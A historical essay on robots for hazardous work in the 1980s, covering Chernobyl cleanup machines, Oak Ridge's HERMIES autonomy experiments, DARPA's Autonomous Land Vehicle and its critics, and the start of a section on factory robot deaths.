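It made sense to try the robots even though they were unreliable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot can do the work of 40 men who would each receive 10 rem, and that four men must each receive 10 rem to put it in place. The attempt adds 40 man-rem and success avoids 400, so trying the robot reduces the expected total dose if its chance of working is above one in ten. But a planner who needs the roof cleared by a certain date cannot depend on a robot with those odds, and also needs a second method with the equipment ready before the robot fails.

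The Soviet plan provided little equipment between robots and hand tools. Soldiers complained that they lacked small mechanical equipment and were doing vital work with a broom, a bucket and a rag. According to Legasov, the most effective machine on the ground was an ordinary bulldozer with a lead-covered cab. It let the driver use his judgement at the scene while shielding him from much of the radiation, but it was too heavy to put on a roof easily.

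The CIA's *Soviet Purchase of West German Robots for Decontamination at Chernobyl* (1986) reports that in late September the Soviet Union signed a $40 million contract with Blocher for more robots and support equipment. The contract came too late for the first round of clearing, which the soldiers had already finished by the end of that month.

A permanent emergency service would have saved time, but it would not have been enough. German nuclear operators had founded such a service, the KHG, in 1977 (Karlsruher Institut für Technologie, *Kerntechnische Hilfsdienst GmbH*, 2011), so West Germany had machines to send. They failed on the roof, where the conditions were ones nobody had tested them for. Russia's emergencies ministry (МЧС России, 2022) dates its first robot unit to 1997 and cites Chernobyl as one of the reasons for creating it.

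A robot also counts as available only if people can use it without receiving the radiation dose it was meant to spare them. The 1993 account of STR-1 called for robots that nobody would have to set up, maintain or retrieve by hand. More than ten years after the accident, staff at the ruined reactor still carried remote machines to each job and operated them from nearby. Carteret and colleagues pointed out that this kept the cables short but exposed the crew. They recommended starting with simple machines in accessible places, testing them in simulated conditions and planning how to recover one that broke down.

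Yuri Semiolenko, the official responsible for decontaminating Chernobyl, told a conference of roboticists at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh that robots had been unable to handle the cleanup. Anderson reports in *Soviet Official Admits That Robots Couldn't Handle Chernobyl Cleanup* that Semiolenko put the cost of the cleanup at about $2 billion and said the Soviets had sent in machines ranging from converted moon rovers to radio-controlled bulldozers. Radiation, moisture and debris stopped them one after another, and the Soviets turned to manpower. Anderson calls this the first such admission, although Legasov had already said in 1987 that robots were no great remedy.

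Semiolenko also said that American robots could have reduced the human toll, but that bureaucratic ineptness and the lack of an agreement between the two countries had kept them away. His audience had reason to welcome this, since some of the best-known American machines came from the same university. Whether the robots could have helped remains a guess, because the vehicles that had worked at Three Mile Island faced at most about a tenth of the highest dose rates on the Chernobyl roof.

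The United States eventually sent a robot to Chernobyl, but it was little used. The Department of Energy and NASA spent $3 million on Pioneer, a remotely operated vehicle for mapping the ruin and drilling samples from its walls. Nextgov's *DOE unveils system to survey Chornobyl reactor* (1999) reports that Ukrainian approval was still uncertain and that officials worried about the robot's effect on jobs. People were still dashing into the reactor for a few seconds at a time to take photographs. According to ChernobylX, Pioneer never worked at the station and stayed in a training centre in the town of Slavutych.

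## Oak Ridge's autonomous robots for hazardous sites

Human operators controlled the main robots at both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. In 1983, between the two accidents, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee opened the Center for Engineering Systems Advanced Research (CESAR) to develop machines that could do such work without an operator. CESAR was the decade's clearest civilian attempt at autonomy for hazardous jobs, while DARPA, the American military's research agency, worked on a self-driving vehicle. The Department of Energy paid for CESAR as basic research, and the Army and Air Force later added money.

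In *Intelligent-Machine Research at CESAR* (1987), the centre's director, Charles Weisbin, wrote that CESAR's long-range goal was to enable the machine to "make as many decisions as possible", so that the human could spend more time supervising and reviewing. He was willing to leave a decision to a person if there was enough time and the decision did not need much information or a long chain of reasoning. He hoped that robots would not only protect workers but also reproduce scarce expertise and avoid the mistakes people make when they are frightened or tired.

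CESAR called its robots HERMIES, short for "Hostile Environment Robotic Machine Intelligence Experiment Series". *HERMIES-I* (1985) describes the first as a prototype with many of the main features needed for remote work in hazardous places. The researchers had begun to use it for navigation experiments. Its successor, HERMIES-II, was a cheap machine on two driven wheels, with a pair of arms taken from a home robot. It carried its own batteries, but larger computers elsewhere in the laboratory did most of its planning and sent it commands by radio.

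### From a sonar scan to a move

HERMIES-II navigated mainly by sonar. A sensor sent a pulse of sound, and a computer calculated the distance to the nearest object from the time the echo took to return. Five sensors were mounted in a ring on a turning head. A scan of the half-circle in front of the robot originally took 80 seconds, but faster motors cut this to 7.

The robot radioed the results to the planning computer, which added them to a map. In one version of the software, the map was a grid of squares, each marked clear, blocked or not yet observed.

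Matthew Hall, a researcher at Oak Ridge, developed a program that chose a path across this grid by treating clear squares as electrical conductors and blocked squares as insulators. It applied an imaginary voltage between the robot and its goal, and the robot followed the strongest current. If two equally wide corridors lead to the goal and one is twice as long, the shorter one carries twice the current, so the robot takes it. No current flows through a dead end, so the robot avoids any that are already on the map. The calculation took only a few seconds. When the path reached a square the robot had not observed, the program requested another scan, updated the map and continued.

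The planning computer moved the robot by sending it short commands, such as to go forward two feet. The robot counted the turns of its wheels to measure how far it had gone. Its top speed was about 15 centimetres a second, roughly a tenth of walking pace.

A separate sonar sensor pointed straight ahead and worked continuously during each forward movement. If it detected something unexpected within about 0.7 metres, the robot stopped without waiting for a command and reported how far it had travelled. The navigation program then paused until an expert system had decided what to do.

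### Five responses to an obstacle

The expert system asked for three more sonar readings. Two readings straight ahead, a fixed time apart, showed whether the object was moving, and a third at a higher level showed whether it was tall. A set of 32 if-then rules then led to one of five responses:

| What the robot detects | What it does |
|---|---|
| A stationary object more than 3 feet (0.9 metres) tall | Plans a new route from where it is |
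| A stationary object less than 3 feet tall | Picks it up, puts it to one side and continues |
| An object that has moved out of the way | Continues |
| An object moving away | Waits for it to clear the path, then continues |
| An object moving towards the robot | Checks left and right and moves aside if it can; otherwise returns to its starting position and checks again |

The robot did not need anyone's approval for these actions, which puts it at about level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The rules were easy to read, and an engineer could change the robot's behaviour by editing them. This is a safety advantage because a reviewer can go through 32 rules before the robot moves and look for cases where they give a bad answer.

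The rule for short objects could easily give a bad answer, because the robot could measure an object's height but not its weight. To fill this gap, Weisbin states that anything shorter than 3 feet "is guaranteed to be light enough to lift". The researchers could make this true in their laboratory by choosing what they put on the floor. In a nuclear plant, though, a short object could be a lead brick, which weighs about 11 kilograms at 5 by 10 by 20 centimetres, or a valve that is bolted down. The rules as Weisbin lists them would also send the robot to pick up a collapsed worker, who would be stationary and less than 3 feet high.

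The response to approaching objects also depended on conditions in the laboratory. HERMIES-II needed more than six seconds to move a metre aside, and a person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers more than eight metres in that time. The robot could therefore avoid only something that approached very slowly or from far away, and a pedestrian would have to step around it.

### Dead ends, cold air and foam

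Weisbin was open about how easily the robots went wrong. One of his examples is a navigation rule that seems sensible. The robot turns towards its goal and takes a sonar reading. If the way is clear, it heads straight for the goal, and if not, it takes the open path closest to the direct line. In either case it travels half the remaining distance to the goal and then repeats the process, so it covers open ground quickly and takes smaller, more careful steps as it nears the goal.

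The robot can get stuck in a dead-end corridor if the goal is just behind the wall. The direct way is blocked, so the robot turns about 90 degrees, finds an open path and starts to move away from the goal. After a short distance, it checks again and finds the way towards the goal open for half the remaining distance, so it turns around and drives into the same dead end. It repeats this for ever because it has no memory of having been there.

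Every step in this loop follows the rule correctly and no component has failed, so a fault alarm would not go off. A supervisor who checked the robot occasionally would see it moving normally. She would need a record of where it had been to notice the problem.

Weisbin's solution was to give the robot a memory and mark blocked areas as off limits for a time, which gradually pushes it out of the dead end. The marks are temporary because a passage may be blocked only while somebody moves a trolley. If the robot forgets them too soon, it returns to the dead end, but if it remembers them too long, it ignores a route that has opened up. Weisbin listed "what shall we allow the robot to forget?" among the problems for future research.

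CESAR also worked on letting a robot remember what it had learned on earlier journeys. Iyengar and his colleagues developed a method in which the robot recorded each journey as a network of stopping points and paths. The robot combined these networks into a map of clear areas and obstacles, so that on later journeys it could travel directly through areas it already knew and use its sensors for the rest.

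The air temperature in the room could also make the map wrong. Sound travels about 2% more slowly at 16°C than at 27°C, so a sonar calibrated at 27°C will receive its echoes late in a 16°C room and overestimate every distance. Weisbin calculated that this 11-degree difference would produce an error of 19.8 centimetres at a range of 11 metres.

The error is proportional to distance, so at the robot's stopping distance of 0.7 metres it is only just over a centimetre. It is much more harmful in a map that combines scans from several places. At 11 metres, the robot records a wall about 20 centimetres too far away, but at 2 metres it records the same wall less than 4 centimetres too far away. The map then shows two walls about 16 centimetres apart, and the computer has to determine which is real. A thermometer would correct most of this error, but only if someone had anticipated the effect of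 temperature.

Polyurethane foam caused a more dangerous error. In early experiments, the researchers had robot arms try to grasp foam blocks, but the foam absorbed so much sound that the sonar could not detect them. When the sonar overestimates a distance, the robot still detects an object, but without an echo, the forward sensor does not stop the robot and none of the 32 rules applies. Better rules cannot fix this, so the robot needs another kind of sensor, and CESAR was already adding cameras.

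### Finding the danger light

The next robot, HERMIES-IIB, carried its planning computers on board, so it no longer needed a radio link to make decisions. *A demonstration of autonomous navigation and machine vision using the HERMIES-IIB robot* describes an early experiment in which researchers placed the robot at an arbitrary point in a room without giving it any information about the room's contents. It found its way around stationary and moving obstacles, moved small ones aside, searched for a control panel and read the meters.

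In *Autonomous Discovery and Learning by a Mobile Robot in Unstructured Environments* (1989), Pin, de Saussure and colleagues had the robot use the panel as well. The panel had two meters, four buttons with lamps, two levers and a danger light. The robot had to turn off the danger light by using the buttons and levers in the correct sequence, which depended on the panel's initial state.

The researchers had a copy of the robot's software learn these sequences on a simulated panel instead of programming them. They gave it a list of basic actions, such as pushing a button or moving a lever left or right. It tried the actions one after another until a lamp or meter showed that one was correct, kept that action and looked for the next. It then grouped the problems that had the same solution and looked for what they had in common. For example, the left meter might read higher than the right in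 every problem of one group. When given a new problem, it tried the solution of the group that fitted best and went back to trial and error if that failed.

After 14 training problems, the software could solve any new state of this panel without a mistake. The researchers copied what it had learned to the robot, turned on the danger light on the real panel and sent the robot across the room. On the way, the robot moved a small obstacle, replanned its route when a large moving object blocked it, and stopped for a pedestrian. It identified the panel, moved up to it and switched off the light.

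This was an impressive combination of skills for 1989, but the panel made learning easy because a lamp or meter immediately confirmed each correct action. The valve light at Three Mile Island, by contrast, had misled the operators. Pin and colleagues also considered panels that give no feedback until the whole sequence is right. If the order matters, five actions can be done in 120 orders. They shortened the search by having the robot try lists of nine actions. Each list contains five different orders, so 24 lists are enough. With ten actions, however, the same method could need 362,880 lists.

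A robot also cannot learn by trial and error on a running reactor, so Pin and colleagues trained theirs on a simulator that could return to any state. The robot's safety then depends on how closely the simulator matches the plant, including the faults that make an emergency unusual.

Pin and colleagues reported that the robot did much better than people, who made many errors, repeated them and did not consistently improve. The people were students working at CESAR who had to learn an arbitrary scheme the researchers had programmed into the panel. A plant operator knows what each control physically does, so the comparison is weak evidence about who would do better in a real control room.

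### Fourteen successes in twenty trials

*Performance of Multiple Tasks by an Autonomous Robot* (Beckerman, Barnett and colleagues, 1990) reports a series of trials to measure how often HERMIES-IIB succeeded, which a successful demonstration does not show. The robot had to cross a floor with obstacles, find the control panel, position itself in front of it, read it and operate the controls. For the last steps, it had to stop inside a zone only 3 inches deep and 2 inches wide, and to use both arms it had to face the panel to within 2 degrees.

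In the most recent series, the robot completed everything in 14 of 20 trials. Three trials failed because a wheel stuck slightly and left the robot 5 degrees off line. Two failed because the arm did not push a button far enough to light its lamp, and one failed because the robot misread the panel.

Beckerman and colleagues put the success rate at over 90% in the absence of mechanical problems. Excluding both the wheel and button failures gives 14 out of 15, or 93%, but excluding only the wheel failures gives 14 out of 17, or 82%. The higher figure is useful for judging the software, and the researchers pointed out that the robot was a home-made prototype. The overall rate of 14 out of 20, or 70%, matters more to someone who needs the robot to turn off a danger light. With only 20 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%.

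The researchers had also adapted the room to the robot:

- They covered the boxes that served as obstacles with a material that reduced misleading sonar reflections.
- They always left at least one corridor 1.5 metres wide for a robot 0.9 metres across.
- They ruled out routes close to the laboratory's hard, smooth walls, which reflected sound badly.
- They limited glare, shadows and clutter around the panel, which could confuse the cameras.

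The floor was smooth and level, so the robot could keep track of its position by its wheels. But the path planner still could not find a usable corridor when boxes stood in a row like a picket fence or closed off a space like a canyon.

CESAR's papers describe these surroundings as unstructured, which was true in that the robot did not know where anything was. But the researchers had chosen what kinds of objects it would meet and how those objects would reflect sound and light. In a damaged reactor building, the robot would not know the layout, and nobody would have chosen the objects to suit it. Beckerman and colleagues considered the robot robust to the things they had allowed to vary, but less robust than they would have liked given everything they had controlled.

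Few other groups had got this far with a working machine. *Proceedings of the 1989 CESAR/CEA workshop on autonomous mobile robots* (1990) reports that CESAR gave its demonstration on the robot HERMIES-IIB, while its French partners from the Commissariat à l'Energie Atomique showed parts of theirs in a computer simulation. Participants also discussed how to set up standard tests for autonomous robots.

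### A robot big enough to do the work

HERMIES-IIB weighed 91 kilograms, ran for about 20 minutes on its batteries and had arms too weak and imprecise for real maintenance. *Research in Autonomous Robotics at ORNL Using HERMIES-III* (Weisbin, Burks and colleagues, 1989) presented a much larger successor. It would weigh 1,230 kilograms and run for three to four hours. Its arm had seven joints and could lift 15 kilograms, and a laser scanner would measure the shapes of objects around it.

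The researchers chose valve adjustment as the main test. HERMIES-III was to find a control panel in a room it had not seen, work out from the meters what was wrong, and get through a network of pipes to the right valve. After adjusting the valve, it would go back to the panel to check that the problem had gone. The researchers planned to hide some valves behind pipes and to give the robot only the equivalent of preliminary drawings. They could also change the angle of each valve between trials. This answers some of the criticism of the earlier tests, because the robot would have to cope with a range of conditions instead of one well-prepared room.

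A machine of this size could hurt someone. At full speed it carried about ten times as much energy as HERMIES-IIB, and the tip of its arm could move at 3 metres a second. Weisbin and colleagues listed program errors and faults in the computers or motor drives as possible causes of a collision, and planned several precautions. Only authorised people could enter the test area, and a key switch stopped anyone else from operating the robot. Flashing lights warned that the motors had power. If the computer crashed, a signal would cut off the motors, and each corner had a large red stop button.

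The robot was designed to free people from having to control it continuously, but at least two people had to be present whenever it ran during its tests. One of them had only to watch it and hold down a switch connected to it by radio. The motors lost power if that person released the switch or the radio contact failed.

This was sensible for an experimental machine, and the robot would stop if the observer fainted or walked away. The switch gave less protection if the observer kept hold of it but stopped paying attention. It would also be hard to use in a contaminated building, where nobody could go in to restart a robot that had lost contact.

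### Passing control between robot and operator

A mostly autonomous robot still needs help when it meets something its rules do not cover, so CESAR wanted an operator to be able to take over and later return control to the robot. *Research in mobile robotics at ORNL/CESAR* summarises an experiment in which HERMIES-IIB made "smooth transitions" between autonomy and teleoperation. Teams from universities in Florida, Michigan, Tennessee and Texas took part as members of a programme to develop robots for advanced nuclear power stations.

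*A Hardware/Software Environment to Support R&D in Intelligent Machines* (Mann, 1990) describes how HERMIES-III later cleaned up a simulated chemical spill. The robot started with a map of the area around the spill and planned a route. It avoided unexpected obstacles, located the debris and removed it with a vacuum cleaner attached to its arm. It then looked for more debris and repeated the process until it could find none. A graphical display showed an operator what the robot was doing throughout the job, and she could intervene.

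Control can pass safely between a robot and its operator only if every part of the machine takes commands from the same source. If the operator is driving the wheels while a program is still moving the arm, the robot may hit something. In HERMIES-III, separate programs shared information through a common memory, but each could write only to its own part of it. A single value recorded the state of the whole system, and only one program could change it. The others read this value and acted on it. This design made conflicting commands less likely, but an error in the program that set the value would affect the whole robot.

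The operator also has to know enough to take over. The display helped with Bainbridge's problem of the operator who takes over a process without knowing its current state, since it showed what state the robot was in. But Mann does not report how often operators intervened, how long they took to understand the situation or whether they made mistakes. The experiments are good evidence that the switch between modes worked technically, but much weaker evidence that someone who had been reviewing the robot's work for an hour could rescue it in an emergency.

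### From the laboratory to real sites

CESAR built the HERMIES robots as test beds and ran the experiments in a laboratory where people could work beside the machines. The experiments therefore did not test whether the on-board computers would survive intense radiation, or whether a crew could clean and recover the robot. Those problems had strongly affected which machines succeeded at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

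The researchers were more cautious about practical work than about their demonstrations. In *Risky business*, an article for a computer magazine, Millman and Roberts (1991) wrote that totally independent robots still existed only in fiction and in the minds of visionaries. They quoted Mann, who by then led intelligent systems research at Oak Ridge: "We have not yet solved the learning problem." Two years earlier, HERMIES-IIB had learned to operate its panel without a mistake, but learning one panel with nine indicators is a small part of learning to work in a plant. *Robotics and artificial intelligence for hazardous environments*, a CESAR paper from 1993, also conceded that it was still difficult for commercial robots to replace people completely in complex hazardous work.

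CESAR then tried to introduce autonomy into field work more gradually. With Remotec, a company in Oak Ridge, it added computers and sensors to the Andros, a remote-controlled robot already on the market. The original controls still worked, so experienced operators needed little retraining, and the researchers could automate parts of a job and leave the rest to them.

People still drove the robots in the best-known recent nuclear work, including the sampling of melted fuel at Fukushima in 2025. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne's New Dual-Armed Telerobotic System for Hazardous Waste Cleanup Successfully Demonstrated* (2024) describes a machine with two arms that copy a person's movements, much as Goertz's did at the same laboratory in the 1940s. Tech Briefs' *A Telerobotic System to Revolutionize Hazardous Nuclear Waste Clean Up* reports that it was tested successfully at Oak Ridge in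 a mock-up without radioactive material. The system was designed to give the operator more dexterity, and the operator still made the decisions.

In *Digitally Optimized Autonomous Robotic Systems for Hanford Waste Tank Handling*, D'Andrea, Houck and colleagues summarise the second year of a Department of Energy project on autonomous robots for the Hanford site in Washington State, where underground tanks hold waste from making plutonium for weapons. The project is evidence that the department still wants autonomous machines, but not that any are working in the tanks. These few cases cannot describe every nuclear site, and some robots may well steer around obstacles or repeat an inspection route by themselves. But the cases suggest that a person still directed the most delicate work in contaminated places in 2025, and none gives reason to think this had changed by 2026.

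## DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle

In 1984, DARPA hired the aerospace company Martin Marietta to build the Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV), which was meant to drive itself outdoors. It was to be much larger than Oak Ridge's HERMIES robots, which were tested on a smooth laboratory floor among obstacles the researchers had chosen. The ALV was the showcase of Strategic Computing, DARPA's programme to develop intelligent machines. DARPA had announced the programme in October 1983 and planned to spend about $600 million on it in the first five years.

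### A scout without a crew

The army expected future battles to have no clear front line and to expose soldiers to lethal weapons almost everywhere. Leighty and Lane (1985) wrote in *Developing Technologies for Army Autonomous Land Vehicles* that the army saw value in using unmanned vehicles for reconnaissance and resupply, and as weapons platforms. An unmanned scout vehicle, for example, could cross a minefield without risking a crew's lives.

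A remotely driven scout would protect soldiers just as well, so DARPA had other reasons for wanting an autonomous one. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, traces the choice to a disagreement inside the agency. Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, mainly wanted to pay for better chips, parallel computers and artificial intelligence. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought generals and members of Congress would support only products they could picture. He also expected a product with fixed deadlines to "pull" the research along. Kahn suggested an underwater vehicle, but the navy was already doing secret work of that kind, so he reluctantly accepted a land vehicle for the army.

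The ALV suited Cooper's purpose because it needed so much computing. DARPA estimated that the vehicle's vision system would require 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, compared with the 30 to 40 million available in 1983.

According to the National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002), the original plan called for 10 km/h on roads in 1985 and 80 km/h by 1990. Off-road driving was to begin in 1987 at 5 km/h and reach 10 km/h by 1989. Clinton Kelly, who organised the ALV work at DARPA, had asked vision researchers what they could achieve and then added about 20% to their answers. When they objected, he settled on a compromise that they still considered too difficult. Leighty and Lane give the 1990 target as only 50 km/h, so DARPA may have lowered it by the time they wrote.

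### From a picture to a steering command

The ALV was an eight-wheeled vehicle about 3 metres wide, with a colour television camera at the front and a fibreglass shell full of computers. It steered like a tank, by driving its left and right wheels at different speeds.

Lowrie, Thomas and colleagues (1985), in *The Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) Preliminary Road-Following Demonstration*, explain how it followed a road:

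1. A computer combined the red, green and blue parts of the camera's picture to make the road stand out. It blurred the result to hide the stones in the surface, then used a brightness threshold to sort every pixel into road or background.
2. It traced the boundary of the road area to find the left and right edges.
3. It converted the edges into positions on the ground. It assumed that the nearest stretch of road lay in the same plane as the vehicle. Further ahead, it assumed that the two edges were parallel and used the point where they seemed to meet in the picture to calculate the slope.
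4. It marked the centre of the road at several distances and gave each mark a confidence score. The score depended on how closely the measured width matched the real one, so a 6-metre road that measured 4.5 metres scored 75 out of 100.
5. A navigation program checked how well the new marks fitted the previous path. If the overall confidence was too low, it discarded them. Otherwise it drew a smooth curve through them.
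6. A control program compared the vehicle's position, heading and speed with this curve 25 times a second and adjusted the drive to the wheels.

The first four steps took about 2.4 seconds and the fifth about 0.3 seconds more, so the vehicle was always following a curve from an earlier picture. Lowrie and colleagues calculated how fast it could do this while staying within half a metre of the centre of the road. They estimated the steering error at 0.3 metres plus 2% of the distance covered on one curve, which meant that each curve was accurate enough for 10 metres. The vehicle also had to receive a new curve before it reached the end of the old one. In the worst case, this took twice the processing time for one picture:

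speed < 10 metres ÷ (2 × processing time)

At 5 km/h, the computer had about 3.6 seconds to process each picture. Leighty and Lane report that it later took 1.75 seconds, which by this formula allows about 10 km/h. They also say the processor was almost at its limit at that speed. At 80 km/h, the computer would have had less than a quarter of a second.

The laser scanner that Martin Marietta added to measure distances had a range of 20 metres. A vehicle travelling at 80 km/h covers that distance in 0.9 seconds, so faster computers alone would not have been enough for driving at that speed.

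### The demonstrations

DARPA added a first demonstration in May 1985, six months earlier than planned. The ALV had to drive 1 kilometre along a paved road near Denver at 5 km/h. Engineers had surveyed the road's centre to within 15 centimetres, and if the vision system failed, the vehicle could follow this stored map for up to a quarter of the distance.

The Autonomous Land Vehicle covered 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, an average of 3.5 km/h, which is slower than walking. The camera guided it for 870 metres, or 86% of the way. The target speed was 5 km/h, which Leighty and Lane give as the actual speed.

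DARPA overstated the Autonomous Land Vehicle's lead when it claimed that no other autonomous vehicle had ever driven even a hundredth as fast. The National Research Council mentions a Japanese vehicle that could follow roads at up to 30 km/h in 1977, using special hardware to track white lines. The claim makes more sense as a comparison with research robots that used general-purpose vision, such as the Stanford Cart, which took about five hours to travel 30 metres.

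In a November 1985 test, the ALV could not use the map as a substitute for vision. It had to drive at 10 km/h on a straight road, take a sharp bend at 3 km/h, stop at a T-junction, turn round and drive back. It passed, although Roland and Shiman describe its behaviour as often erratic.

By November 1987 the vehicle could reach 20 km/h on the road, and it averaged 14 km/h in that month's demonstration. It also steered around plastic rubbish bins at up to 8 km/h.

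The ALV first drove cross-country using its own sensors in August 1987. Hughes, another contractor, had written software that planned a route from a digital map and steered around gullies, bushes and rocks. In trials over about a year, the ALV travelled at 3.5 to 5 km/h and completed about three-quarters of its runs. A person in a pickup truck drove the same course at 10 km/h.

The ALV could reliably detect only obstacles at least 60 to 90 centimetres high, so the engineers chose routes without smaller ones. Ditches were still a major problem, and cross-country driving was mostly limited to dry conditions in daylight. The National Research Council warns that the speeds it reached do not show how the vehicle would have performed on unknown ground. That is a serious limitation for a scout vehicle, which has to enter places nobody has checked.

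| Goal | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Road speed in 1985 | 10 km/h | 3.5 km/h in May; 10 km/h by late 1985 or 1986 |
| Road speed in 1986 | 20 km/h | Reached 20 km/h in 1987 |
| Avoiding obstacles on the road | From 1986 | Demonstrated in November 1987 |
| Off-road speed in 1987 | 5 km/h | 3.5 to 5 km/h on selected routes |
| Off-road speed in 1989 | 10 km/h | DARPA cancelled the project in 1988 |
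| Road speed in 1990 | 80 km/h | DARPA cancelled the project in 1988 |

The date for 10 km/h is uncertain. Leighty and Lane, in a paper dated October 1985, put it at the end of that year, while the National Research Council gives 1986.

During these tests, a person gave the ALV its instructions before it set off, and the vehicle then steered itself without needing approval. A deadman switch, like the one on the largest HERMIES robot, could halt it if it went out of control.

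### Shadows, mud and autumn sun

Light and dirt affected the vision system so much that its performance varied from month to month and even from test to test. It could normally distinguish the pavement from the dirt beside it, but heavy vehicles working around the ALV carried dirt onto the road. In autumn, the lower sun reflected brightly off polished pebbles in the tarmac. Tree shadows and fresh asphalt patches also confused the system. The National Research Council explains that the edge of a shadow is typically much stronger in a picture than the edge of a road.

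The geometry caused other errors. If a pothole broke one side of the road, the two edges could appear to spread apart with distance, and the calculation would then show the road ahead folding back over the vehicle. Lowrie and colleagues added a check that rejected such results.

The University of Maryland, which supplied much of the vision software, then replaced this method with one that assumed the road was flat. The new method was fast but worked only on level ground. A third version could handle hills but not curves, and a fourth could handle curves but ran too slowly on the ALV's computers.

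The confidence scores gave some protection, because the vehicle could reject a picture in which the road had the wrong width or suddenly changed direction. But a long shadow running beside the road at about the right distance could pass both tests, and the program would then give the wrong edge a high score and steer by it.

### Why the project ended

DARPA intended the ALV both as a test vehicle for university researchers and for public demonstrations. Roland and Shiman argue that the demonstrations crowded out the research. Kelly invited the press, and a public failure could have damaged the whole Strategic Computing programme, so Martin Marietta chose proven technology and concentrated on the next required task. Its staff ran more than 400 tests in the two months before one demonstration, which left little time for anyone else's experiments.

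The deadlines also encouraged narrow solutions. One contractor's obstacle-avoidance program worked only on roads, so the company could not test it in a car park. The emphasis on speed drew effort away from problems that researchers could study better at low speed, such as how best to separate the road from the rest of an image.

In *Three Anecdotes from the DARPA Autonomous Land Vehicle Project*, Shapiro (2008) recalls writing a route-planning program while two senior managers looked on. One wanted it to be "more AI-like" and the other wanted more of an engineering approach. He writes that DARPA was having the same argument, and that the outcome made the project more applied.

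Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, who had their own DARPA funding, built a separate test van called Navlab. It moved at 10 centimetres a second in its early tests, and they could try risky ideas on it without an audience. Their previous vehicle had no public demonstrations to prepare for either, but it also had trouble finding the edges of grey asphalt, and it sometimes mistook tree trunks for roads. The demonstration schedule may have led Martin Marietta to choose poorer solutions, but it did not create the vision problem. Regular outdoor driving also exposed difficulties that the researchers might have missed in a laboratory.

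On 6 November 1987, the day after a successful demonstration, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers reviewed the project. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised Martin Marietta's work but called the project "too much demo-driven". DARPA dropped the yearly targets and offered the ALV to researchers as a shared test vehicle. Few used it, and many preferred to take its recorded pictures back to their own laboratories.

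The first phase had cost more than $13 million, and keeping the vehicle available would cost another $3 million to $4 million a year. The army had no requirement for robotic combat vehicles at the time. One officer, not understanding that the ALV was a research vehicle, complained that something so large, slow and white would be an easy target. In April 1988, a few days after Kelly left the agency, DARPA cancelled the project because of its cost and lack of users, not because of an accident or a finding that it was unsafe.

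### The critics and their answers

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) grew out of an electronic discussion group for people worried about nuclear war, which began in 1981 at a Xerox research centre in California. In 1984 CPSR published a critique of Strategic Computing.

One of its arguments was that intelligent machines would meet situations their designers had not foreseen. Engineers can test a machine only in conditions they think of, and a battlefield presents many others, some of them created by an enemy. A machine that passes every test may therefore still fail to act sensibly in a new situation.

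CPSR also argued that faster warfare would push commanders to delegate more decisions to machines. If an attack leaves only seconds to respond, a commander has little choice but to let a computer act. If both sides do this, the fighting speeds up and leaves people less time still. The veto at level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale then becomes worthless, as it does with a long signal delay. A machine intended only to advise could end up making the decisions without anyone having decided that it should.

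Roland and Shiman report that members also expected the scout to become a robot tank. The members asked who would write its rules for opening fire, and how a computer would recognise friendly troops or children. Many people suspected that the programme was a front for the planned missile defence.

DARPA presented the ALV as a reconnaissance vehicle. Leighty and Lane add that its main purpose was to develop navigation technology. In their plan, a human operator would set the mission's goals and limits, and the vehicle would request help if it could not find an acceptable route. This reasonably answers the worry about human control, but it works only if the vehicle can detect when it needs help. Their paper also lists unmanned weapons platforms among the possible uses, so the critics had good reason to doubt that the technology would be used only for scouting.

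Cooper based his case for the programme on artificial intelligence, the part CPSR trusted least. He told Congress in 1983 that the armed forces had little use for computers that only did large numerical calculations, and needed machines that could process symbols. He also used Japan's ambitious computing programme to win support, though even a real Japanese lead would not have answered CPSR's doubts about reliability. Privately, he thought the Japanese were far behind.

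In December 1984 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, gave a generally positive review of the programme's military uses. Two panel members, Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett, dissented in part. Brooks had led software development for IBM's System/360 computers, and Everett had helped develop the SAGE air defence system. Neither man was trying to stop the programme, but both doubted that artificial intelligence was as ready as the plan suggested, and Brooks thought the plan favoured glamorous ideas over achievable ones.

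In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, Jacky accuses the programme's defenders in the Defense Department of bluster and its supporters among computer scientists of evasion. He was a committed opponent, so his account is better evidence of how bitter the dispute became than of how good their replies were.

The ALV's record strongly supports CPSR's argument about unforeseen situations, at least as it applied to vision. The engineers knew their test road well and had no enemy trying to fool the cameras, yet ordinary mud and autumn sunlight still caused failures. The ALV never made decisions to open fire, so its record is not direct evidence about them, but an autonomous weapon would also need to interpret its surroundings correctly and make much finer distinctions. The ALV sometimes detected members of the test team and steered around them, but it could do so without recognising them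 as people.

The ALV's record contains almost no evidence about the pressure to delegate authority to machines. The vehicle never served with troops and was slower off-road than a person in a pickup truck, so no commander had reason to give it more authority in order to keep up with a battle.

The doubts about readiness were justified for the ALV but not for every goal in the plan. By 1991, only a year after DARPA's original target date, a Carnegie Mellon system called ALVINN had exceeded 80 km/h on roads. It used a neural network, which learned to steer from examples of a person driving. A team at the Bundeswehr University in Munich had already reached 100 km/h on German motorways in the 1980s, but its vehicle did not detect obstacles, and shadows or puddles could still cause errors.

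## Deaths caused by factory robots and the first safety rules

Engineers watched the research robots of the 1980s with a stop switch at hand. Factory robots were much simpler, and most only replayed recorded movements, but they worked every day among ordinary employees. Japan had more than 90,000 of them by 1982. The usual estimate for the United States that year was 6,200, but the two countries counted differently. The American figure came from a count that found only about 28,000 robots worldwide, fewer than Japan reported for itself.

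### Robert Williams, 1979

Robert Williams worked at Ford's casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, where automatic transfer vehicles moved parts in and out of a storage area several levels high. According to the Michigan Court of Appeals in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987), he went into the third level in January 1979 to investigate a malfunction, and one of the vehicles struck him from behind and crushed him. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* gives a different account, in which he was fetching a part himself and the robot's arm hit his head. The court's version is probably more reliable because it comes from the lawsuit, but the appeal was about who should pay, and the judges did not re-examine the accident.

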